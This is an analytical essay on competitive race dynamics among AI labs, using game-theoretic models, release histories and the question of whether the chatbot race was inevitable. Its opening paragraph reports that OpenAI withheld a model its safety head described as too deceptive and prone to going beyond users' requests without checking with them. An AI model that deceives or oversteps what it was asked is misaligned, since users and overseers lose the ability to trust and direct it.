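The decision on September 28 is better evidence. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. No outsider had been hurt, and the model was by all accounts much better at working without help, which is what customers pay for. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for a decision it seemed to have made alone, but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one making it.

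Google released Bard in 2023 over its reviewers' objections, and OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT in two weeks. In 2026 OpenAI faced a stronger competitor than either firm had then, but it withheld a finished model. The delay did fairly little harm to its business, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and already selling. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for the improvement. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

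OpenAI also argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause in training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. They proposed that all developers accept limits on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and show at each new threshold that their safeguards work. They left open where the first threshold should be. The complaint about losing ground is reasonable, but OpenAI was still one of the leading firms after its pause.

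### Anthropic's six weeks

In his September essay, Amodei called for everybody to slow down. The only step he offered to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. The rest of his plan needed agreement among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed him, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all train on, had already spoken against slowing down.

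Until somebody writes the rules, a firm gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down. Agreeing may even be profitable for the leading firm, because a rule that holds every competitor to the same pace protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

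On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first round of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights before it began, and that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied in January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

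Some readers weren't sure that Anthropic had given anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake delay. A third pointed to other sacrifices the essay described, such as moving many researchers from improving the models' abilities to safety work. Nobody outside could check Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude back in 2022. This time it has evaluators on site, so a false account of the delay would be harder to maintain, though they haven't published anything about it yet.

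The timing made the delay easier. OpenAI had lost time to its own safety problems that autumn, so the gap between it and Anthropic was unlikely to change much. Anthropic also appeared able to afford a six-week delay. It had raised $81 billion by selling shares on November 19, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

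Amodei's own estimate of how much progress a delay would lose still deserves some weight. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data a few weeks earlier and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

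### Two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's acceleration forecasts for GPT-4, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

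The forty-two-day wait amounts to a delay of two or three days, because Anthropic postponed a single training run and did not stop its research. In the meantime, its staff can keep running experiments, improving their methods and getting more out of existing models, and they can start the run in January with a better plan than they had in November.

People who think the race was a choice can point out that Anthropic delayed its most important project by six weeks, at a time of fierce competition, and came to no visible harm. The first claim, that no firm can slow down without serious harm, was therefore false for Anthropic in November 2026. People who think slowing alone is futile can point to the two or three days, and this second claim looks strong.

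But the figure doesn't quite prove Kaplan's point. He was talking about stopping, and his reason was that competitors would carry on. The figure is for a partial delay, and it is small at least partly because Anthropic itself carried on, so we can infer little from it about what a complete halt at Anthropic would do. It also measures only when dangerous abilities arrive. Amodei said that the time was for protecting the weights from theft and improving alignment, which would make the next model safer even if it arrived on the same day. It is unclear whether six weeks is enough to do either properly.

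Lifland rates a smaller-sounding promise more highly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait is an experiment, but the delays would add up because it would apply to every such model. If it lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

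*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to look further ahead, to AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay such AI by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants governments to require, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers go on working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates even the 60-day rule would add only about four months.

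## Does the record fit a prisoner's dilemma?

Kaplan argued that it makes little sense for one firm to stop while its competitors carry on. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, to which Amodei compared his decision to hold Claude back in 2022. In that game, each of two prisoners can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei thinks the AI market similarly rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma," he told Perrigo.

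If he is right about 2022 and 2023, no firm could have avoided the race by behaving better on its own. But firms can also end up racing in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Someone who sees only the race therefore can't tell which game produced it.

### Five or three

Suppose two firms each have a finished chatbot, and each must either release it or wait without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one firm, counting money, reputation and anything else its managers care about. The rival's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

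| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 4 | 0 |
| Firm releases (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Firm releases (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

The games differ only in what a firm gets by releasing alone. Let *p* be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival releases. On average, waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*. That is 1 + *p* more than waiting, which is positive for any *p*, so the firm should release whatever it expects its rival to do. In the assurance game, releasing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. That is 3*p* − 1 more than waiting, so releasing is better only if the firm puts the chance of a rival release above one third.

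Suppose the firm thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its rival will release, and then a false rumour raises its estimate to 0.5. In the assurance game, the rumour changes the firm's best choice from waiting (an expected payoff of 3.2, against 2.8 for releasing) to releasing (2.5, against 2 for waiting). The firm launches, its rival does best to launch too, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing is better both before the rumour (4.4 against 3.2) and after it (3.5 against 2), so the rumour doesn't change the firm's choice.

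Therefore, only a prisoner's dilemma supports the claim that the firms had to race whatever they believed about each other. In an assurance game, two firms that trust each other both wait, so a race would have to come from something like mistrust or bad information, which a phone call or a public promise might have corrected. Even a prisoner's dilemma shows only that waiting pays less. It doesn't show that the firms couldn't afford to wait, because the 0 in the table could stand for a bad quarter or for bankruptcy.

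The size of that number matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma in a similar table and cautions against putting much weight on anything but the order of the numbers. That order is enough to tell which game the firms are playing, but in an assurance game, the point at which a firm should stop waiting depends on the numbers themselves. Suppose waiting while the rival releases has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, because the firm has something better to launch soon afterwards. The firm should then release only if it thinks the chance of a rival release is above two thirds, so it would keep waiting despite the rumour.

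### Five ways to change the numbers

Well before ChatGPT, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety even if they would all prefer to spend more. They listed five things that make cooperation easier, and each changes a value in the example. Trust between developers lowers *p*. A larger shared gain from cooperating raises the 4, and a smaller loss for a firm that is cautious when its rivals are not raises the 0. A smaller reward for taking advantage of a cautious rival turns the 5 into a 3. A larger shared loss when everyone cuts corners lowers the 2.

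Askell and colleagues also doubted the assumption that makes racing attractive, because the first company into a market doesn't always keep an advantage. Later entrants can copy its research, learn from its customers and act once the rules are clearer, and some studies have found that arriving late is often better. Askell and colleagues said their own analysis covered one of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

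*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how large the advantage of deploying first must be to start a race. Two firms can each deploy a product now, when it may be unsafe, or test it first and deploy later. A firm that deploys an unsafe product pays a penalty, and a firm that deploys first and safely keeps more than half of the later market. This example assumes a 40% chance that the products are unsafe, a penalty twice the profit from a safe product, and tests that catch every fault. It also assumes that both products are safe or both are unsafe, and that later profits count as much as present ones. By the paper's formulas, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma if the first firm keeps more than five sixths of the later market, because each deploys early whatever the other does, although both would earn more by testing. If the share is between two thirds and five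 sixths, they face an assurance game, in which each deploys early only if it expects the other to. The paper calls the resulting race "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. If the share is below two thirds, both firms test first.

The same two firms with the same dangerous product can therefore be in any of these situations, depending on a market share that nobody could have known in November 2022. OpenAI's staff expected at most 100,000 users in the first week, so they probably didn't think the first popular chatbot would keep five sixths of the market. ChatGPT did keep its lead, so a prisoner's dilemma looks more plausible in hindsight than it could have looked to them.

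In the model, a firm that can learn about its own product by watching a rival's may also delay deployment instead of racing, and let the rival take the risk. That describes 2021 and most of 2022 fairly well. Amodei said Anthropic waited until another company had released a chatbot, and Pichai said Google could do more once people had seen how the technology worked.

### Information about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, predates all of these products. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team would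 mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

More teams and more enmity generally make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does information. The teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including their own. For example, take two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the model's formulas, both choose complete safety if they know nothing. If each knows its own capability, the chance of a disaster is one third, and if each knows both, it is about 42%. A team that knows it is only just ahead cuts its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk, and when the two are close it cuts a lot. (Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if the teams feel little enmity and skill matters little, but ignorance is always safest.)

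OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot, which was true, and was about to launch it, which was false. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a close rival exists is enough to make a team less careful, so accurate news of Claude could have been dangerous too. In an assurance game, accurate news that Anthropic meant to wait would have reassured OpenAI. So whether more openness would have helped in 2022 depends on whether the firms had disclosed their capabilities or their intentions.

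The effect of secrecy also depends on whether a firm can respond to what it learns. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only stable outcome if that risk is low, and holding back is the only one if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, as in an assurance game. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that can hide its progress can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

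Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company makes sense in this model, since he presents them in his September 2026 essay as the way to verify that firms keep their promises to slow down. The model is less useful for 2022. Nobody thought a chatbot that invented facts would put the whole industry out of business, so a firm that cared only about its profits had no such disaster to fear.

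### Microsoft and Google took turns

The table at the start assumes two similar firms choosing at the same time. In search, Microsoft had 3% of the market and Google had more than 90%, and Google could see what Microsoft launched before deciding what to do next. A two-step game describes this better.

In this hypothetical game, payoffs are changes from the situation at the start of 2023. If Microsoft leaves Bing alone, both firms stay at 0. If Microsoft launches a chatbot in Bing and Google does nothing, Microsoft gains 3 and Google loses 4. If Google answers with its own chatbot, Microsoft gains 1 and Google loses 2. Google decides last and loses less by responding, so it responds. Microsoft expects this and launches, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. Once Microsoft has launched, Google can't get back to 0.

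The numbers are invented, but their order is based on Nadella's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He said that "all I need is a few more users", while his competitor had to keep all of its users and gross margin, and that he was looking forward to it. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma for Microsoft, because it preferred the race to a truce. Google would have liked a truce but had nothing to offer for one, except paying Microsoft not to compete.

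Google didn't wait for Microsoft to move first. It had been reorganising its work since December because of ChatGPT, and it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's launch. Microsoft gained almost nothing in search, but that doesn't make the launch a mistake by the logic of the game, because Nadella had to decide based on what he expected in February.

Taking turns can weaken the argument for racing even when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose a rival is certain to release if the firm does, but has only a 10% chance of releasing if the firm waits. With the payoffs in the table, the firm gets 2 by releasing, plus whatever it earns before the rival catches up, and an expected 3.6 by waiting. The dilemma holds only if the rival's choice doesn't depend on the firm's, and Google's response to ChatGPT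 suggests that its choice did depend on OpenAI's.

### Matching the firms to the games

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a firm does best to release once a rival has, so most of what happened after ChatGPT fits either. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products improve with time but whose market shares depend on who is first. Each wants to launch just before the other, so both launch earlier than a firm without competitors would. Qi describes Altman's code red of December 2025 and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge as the "predictable equilibrium outcome" of such a race. They may be, but firms in an assurance game would have done the same once they believed their rivals weren't going to wait. What each firm did when it had no such rival is more informative.

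In the summer of 2022, when no competitor had a popular chatbot, a firm in a prisoner's dilemma should have released Claude, but Anthropic waited. By Amodei's account waiting was expensive, so if only money counts, Anthropic may have been in a prisoner's dilemma and acted against its own interest by cooperating. If his fear of starting a race counts too, releasing alone was worth less to him than waiting, and Anthropic was in an assurance game. Its behaviour matches an assurance game, since it held back while others did and released after OpenAI had. His comparison to a prisoner's dilemma therefore fits the market he was describing better than it fits his own choice. But the evidence is weak, since no published document from 2022 records what he expected OpenAI to do, and Anthropic may have waited only because it lacked servers.

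OpenAI shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and revived it in November. If the rumour caused this, OpenAI behaved like the firm in the assurance game whose estimate of *p* jumped. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* strengthens that reading, citing four people familiar with the matter who said that Altman told employees to speed up a competing product immediately after OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have needed no rumour and could have launched months earlier. But the insiders in the account that Khaleej Times reprinted said the executives also wanted user feedback, which a launch would have provided whatever Anthropic did. And with GPT-4 nearly ready, it should have taken a very convincing rumour to persuade them to launch the chatbot. Settling the matter would require knowing what OpenAI planned to do if Anthropic stayed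 quiet, which none of the published accounts reports.

If feedback was the main reason, OpenAI may have been in a third kind of game, called Deadlock, in which both firms would rather race than both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment whose payoffs can produce such a game, almost by accident. Players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and each gets 2 if both choose unsafe and 1 if both choose safe. Over a whole game, each player earns 59 on average if both always play safe and 68 if both always play unsafe, before subtracting for the risk of losing everything. Racing leaves both players worse off only if that risk is above about 13%. If the risk is lower, or players believe it is, they would rather both race than both play safe.

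OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock. OpenAI was well ahead, and its forecasters had told it that a delay would slow its rivals down. It released anyway, so it apparently preferred releasing to waiting even if its rivals held back, which rules out an assurance game. If it would still have preferred everyone waiting to everyone releasing, as the worry about competitive races in its Charter suggests, its payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. If it agreed with Altman that society adapts best to frequent releases, they were those of Deadlock. Both views existed inside the company, and OpenAI didn't say which one decided the release date.

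Google was not in a prisoner's dilemma before November 2022. It had LaMDA for a year and a half before ChatGPT and kept it from the public, apart from small demonstrations, while no competitor had a popular chatbot. Whatever its leaders' motives, they evidently thought releasing alone was worse than waiting. Once ChatGPT was out, Google no longer had to guess at *p*. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). If that is accurate, the game was about when to release, and OpenAI's launch left Google with months less to prepare.

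A prisoner's dilemma needs at least two players who would each exploit the other's restraint but would both prefer that neither did. The record for 2022 and 2023 shows only one possible player of this kind, OpenAI in March 2023, because Microsoft wanted the race, and Google and Anthropic each held back when they could have gone first.

### What the games leave out

Nobody measured these payoffs. The 5 and the 3 in the table are there to distinguish the two games, and theorists choose their assumptions for similar reasons. Inferring payoffs from what firms did can be circular. If the only evidence that Anthropic preferred to wait is that it waited, the preference can't explain the waiting. There is some other evidence for Anthropic's preference in its 2023 remark about the gap between Claude and what the public could already use. Witnesses disagree about OpenAI's preference in November 2022.

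A firm may also hurry for reasons other than beating its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for future profits, the part of the danger that falls on others, and competition between firms. An impatient firm would rush even as a monopoly, so an early launch is weak evidence of a race.

The models also treat each firm as a single person with one estimate of *p*. OpenAI's executives disagreed about releasing ChatGPT, and only some of them worried about rivals. If one executive put the chance of an Anthropic launch at 0.2 and another put it at 0.5, OpenAI's decision depended on who made the final call. Google's reviewers and senior managers also disagreed about Bard, and probably had very different views of how bad a harmful answer would be. Game theory provides no rule for choosing whose view to treat as Google's.

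The players also helped to set their own payoffs, which a prisoner's dilemma treats as fixed. Anthropic's founders chose a plan that depended on keeping up with the best models, which made falling behind more harmful to the company. Google decided in December 2022 to accept lower fairness scores, which made it easier to launch quickly. Amodei wants to shift the payoffs toward caution by making safety something that customers pay for.

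Role-playing exercises have a related weakness. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. The companies generally ended up racing, and players usually cooperated only when a government stepped in. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These results are weak evidence of a strong pull towards racing. The designers built the game around a race to develop very powerful AI, so players will tend to race.

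Askell and colleagues warned of the same effect outside games. They assumed in their analysis that companies care only about profit, but said that they didn't find this plausible and that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". The assurance game shows how that could happen. If an executive says in public that competitors will never slow down, each competitor has a reason to raise its estimate of *p*, and above one third they should all release. Kaplan's remark in 2026 that competitors were "blazing ahead" may have been accurate, but it could also have given competitors who read it a reason to raise their estimates.

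## Would the race have begun anyway?

Game theory can explain why a firm might release a chatbot after a rival does, but it leaves open whether another firm would have gone first if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. If another firm would have started the same race a few weeks later, OpenAI's decision mainly determined when the race began, and the firms that blame outside pressure for the pace have a much stronger case.

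### The case that no single release mattered

Very little about ChatGPT was secret. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI described its training with human feedback in a paper in early 2022, and Anthropic published its own version of the method that April. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call AI knowledge "leaky" because papers, products and departing researchers carry it to competitors. Their first example is the transformer, which OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used to overtake Google.

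Several firms had also built chatbots. Besides LaMDA, BlenderBot and Claude, there was Character.AI's, which opened to the public in September 2022, and apparently another at Google. Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, reported what Thibault Sottiaux, who worked at DeepMind and now leads OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, had written on X. Sottiaux said he had been on the team behind a chatbot, first called LMChat, that was more or less ChatGPT a year early.

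A firm without its own model could pay for access to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI was already selling, and a competent programmer could have put a chat page in front of it. Firms that wanted to train their own models could rent chips from the big cloud companies if they had the money, and investors were already funding Anthropic, Stability AI and OpenAI.

The best evidence is OpenAI's timetable. The company was planning to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023 anyway, and Microsoft was already building a new Bing around GPT-4. If the executives had voted against the two-week sprint, the public would probably still have gotten a much stronger chatbot from the same two companies within months.

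Image generators had just followed the same pattern. Three separate organisations released DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to the public between April and August 2022. Groups with the same methods and similar hardware tend to release products at about the same time, so it would be odd to credit any one of them with the whole craze.

### Whether, when and in what form

That case combines three claims: that chatbots would have reached the public, that they would have done so at about the same time, and that the same kind of rush would have followed. The first is close to certain. Free chatbots had reached the public before ChatGPT, though none had set off a rush, and it is hard to imagine every firm with a better one keeping it private permanently.

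How much later the race would have begun depends on which events are removed from the history. If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but everything else had stayed the same, the delay would have been short, because OpenAI would probably have released GPT-4 between its January target and the actual date in mid-March.

Sundar Pichai has given the best-known estimate of what rivals would have done if OpenAI had released no chatbot and no GPT-4. In October 2025, at Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, he said "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line". He gave OpenAI credit for going first and compared the moment to 2006, when Google was working on video search and YouTube "came out of nowhere" (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* has the longest version of his answer). He also said that Google's chatbot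 still had many issues and that people wouldn't have been "okay" with Google releasing it. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, he repeated Google's December 2022 argument that it had more reputation to lose than OpenAI.

Pichai knows more about Google's plans than any outsider, but "a few months" looks optimistic. After ChatGPT came out, Google reassigned staff, relaxed its reviews and overruled its testers, and it still took 111 days to open Bard to the public. Without that emergency, Google is unlikely to have moved faster unless a launch was already well advanced. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022, which would support Pichai if true.

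Sottiaux's account suggests otherwise. He says Google was too nervous to release LMChat and barred DeepMind from launching products that might hurt its business. Search would have been just as valuable to Google in the spring of 2023 as in the autumn of 2022, so that obstacle would have remained. His account calls for some caution because he now works for a competitor, though he was describing a team he had belonged to. Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until this year, gave a reason closer to Pichai's. According to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026), he said that the internal chatbot didn't always get things right from the perspective of search and had some safety issues. If Google required a chatbot to be as reliable as search, no model of 2023 would have qualified.

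Pichai also said that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted", meaning that the public would now accept such a product. This is in tension with his estimate of a few months. If OpenAI's launch shifted the window, Google's launch depended on it, and without it those few months might never have started.

Anthropic was also holding back because, by Amodei's account, it was waiting for somebody else to release a chatbot first. So the two firms best placed to replace OpenAI each had a reason to wait, and the release of ChatGPT removed those reasons.

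An example with invented numbers shows how much firms' willingness to release matters. Suppose four firms could each release a good free chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any given month, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one releases in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, so the average wait for the first release is a little over five months. If each firm would rather somebody else went first, and its monthly chance is only 1%, the average wait is about 25 months. The case for inevitability rests mostly on counting working chatbots, but that count is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

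A start-up with little reputation to lose, perhaps one founded by people who had left Google in frustration, would probably have broken the deadlock well before 25 months had passed. Without OpenAI, a hit chatbot in 2023 seems more likely than not, but 2024 is quite possible.

### The form of the rush

The race of 2023 centred on search, the most profitable business any of these firms had. Within about ten weeks, the firms committed billions of dollars and rewrote their review procedures.

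If OpenAI had skipped only the November launch of ChatGPT, most of this would probably have happened anyway, a little later. Microsoft would still have had GPT-4, a small share of the search market and a chief executive who wanted to force Google to respond. Google would have first felt the threat when the new Bing appeared, with a stronger model behind it, and would not have had December to prepare. Its emergency might well have been worse. This is the best argument for OpenAI's claim that releasing a weak chatbot first was the gentler course.

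But the shape of the race depended heavily on Microsoft, which could have started with its office software instead of search, Google's main source of income. Google moved slowly in search even after ChatGPT, and didn't put a full chatbot there for more than two years. If both OpenAI and Microsoft had chosen differently, chatbots might have spread through paid tools for programmers and office workers, and Google might have kept extending its small demonstrations, such as a chatbot that talked about dogs. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E within weeks of the release of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, which is a reason to doubt that this calmer version would have lasted.

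It is harder to judge how much ChatGPT affected investment. Microsoft's investment was coming in any case. The eightfold rise in private investment in generative AI during 2023 must owe something to a product that tens of millions of people had tried, but any hit chatbot would have had that effect. Rivals and investors learned from ChatGPT that ordinary people wanted a chatbot very much, which no published paper had shown. Arbel and Tokson describe a later case in which competitors learned from a release. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

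### What a careful answer would need

A firmer answer depends on which decision is removed, because "no ChatGPT in November", "no OpenAI" and "no Bing" lead to different histories. It also requires documents written at the time that show what the other firms planned before November 30, 2022. Google's launch schedule for LaMDA would show whether Pichai's estimate of a few months had any basis. Microsoft's schedule for Bing, and whatever Anthropic's leaders wrote that summer about the conditions for releasing Claude, would answer much more of the question. Such records can become public, as Kevin Scott's 2019 email did through the government's case against Google.

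"Would there have been a race?" is too vague to answer, so it would also help to ask about measurable things, as OpenAI did when it asked its forecasters about "concrete indicators" of acceleration. One can at least estimate, as a range of dates with probabilities, when a free chatbot would first have reached ten million users or when Google would first have accepted a lower fairness score. The method should then be tested on cases where the answer is known. If it can't roughly reproduce the timing of the image generators from what people knew in early 2022, there is no reason to trust it on chatbots.

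Nobody appears to have done this for the launches of 2022. The estimates above rest on interviews that executives gave afterward, and they could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

If a rival would soon have released much the same chatbot, many people in the industry think this excuses the firm that went first. They argue that holding back would have changed nothing, so the firm isn't responsible for the result.

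The first step is often partly true, and it does reduce the difference that an act makes. If a product does some harm each month it is available, and a rival would have released the same product three months later, going first adds only three months of harm, however long the product stays on the market. Some people would count even those months as a gain. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger from very powerful AI lies in the long, ambiguous period before it arrives, so getting there faster could make the world more stable.

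Firms, however, usually treat the claim that someone else would have released a chatbot as if it also covered how they released their own. Perhaps another company would have put a chatbot on the web in 2023, but that doesn't mean it would have done so over its reviewers' written objections, as Google did with Bard, or tested GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board had seen it, as Microsoft reportedly did. A firm can be the only cause of its own shortcuts even if another company would have released a chatbot in its place.

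Even if the race would have begun without any one firm, the firms that started it are still responsible. Suppose two warehouse guards would each take a bribe to leave the gate open, and a thief pays one of them. If that guard had refused, the thief would have paid the other, and the owner would have lost the same goods. The guard who took the money is still responsible for his part in the theft. If his excuse worked, it would also have worked for the other guard, and nobody would be responsible for a theft that couldn't have happened without one of them. Similarly, four firms may each be right about what the other three would have done, but together they still made the race.

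Responsibility here means owing people an explanation, taking precautions, and repairing the damage where possible, and a firm can have these duties even if its release did not make a large difference. If one firm's restraint would achieve little, the sensible remedy is a rule that binds all of them. An executive who expects someone else to release a similar product therefore has a good reason to support regulation, but only a weak reason to launch.

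The argument that a rival would have released a chatbot anyway is at its worst when acting on it makes it true. OpenAI acted on a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic no longer had its stated reason to wait, and by March it had released Claude. Anyone at OpenAI could then have said, accurately, that Anthropic would have released a chatbot sooner or later, but it did so by March partly because OpenAI had acted on the rumour.

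Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They apply it to governments, whose defensive investments look aggressive to a rival, which then invests more. The same cycle occurs among firms through launch dates and hiring. But Google's fear in January 2023 that Microsoft was about to put a chatbot into Bing was already correct rather than self-fulfilling, because Microsoft had started that project before ChatGPT existed. One way to tell such beliefs apart is to check whether the rival made its plan before or after one's own move.

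### Incentives as the cause

Scholars have argued about this since before chatbots became popular, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give the situation versus the people in it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave the best-known statement of the first view. At the time, most writers divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system misbehaves, and misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means studying how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. This perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. "As with an avalanche," they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope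 became so steep than to ask what set it off.

Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

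By 2022, published methods, finished models, impatient investors and a hugely profitable search business with a single dominant owner had arguably made a race likely, and ChatGPT happened to start it. Some writers on catastrophic risk go further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe and argue that competition forces firms to move fast, because a firm that tests thoroughly will lose to one that doesn't. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, took a similar view in an internal email, writing that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" just then to worry about things that could be fixed later. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation, warns in the Perry World House collection that rapid development is driving firms to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents or war.

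### Race talk as a choice

Critics reply that "race" is itself a chosen description. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The narrative can encourage people to cut corners even if nobody else is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise argues that the race for the best AI makes precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

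Others have asked who benefits from calling the race inevitable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a "veneer of inevitability" around human-level AI, the idea that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that this talk keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse for doing nothing. It also blames people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, because their warnings are effective advertising for the technology's power. That criticism fits Anthropic fairly well, because its founders warned of the danger and then raised billions of dollars to build the technology.

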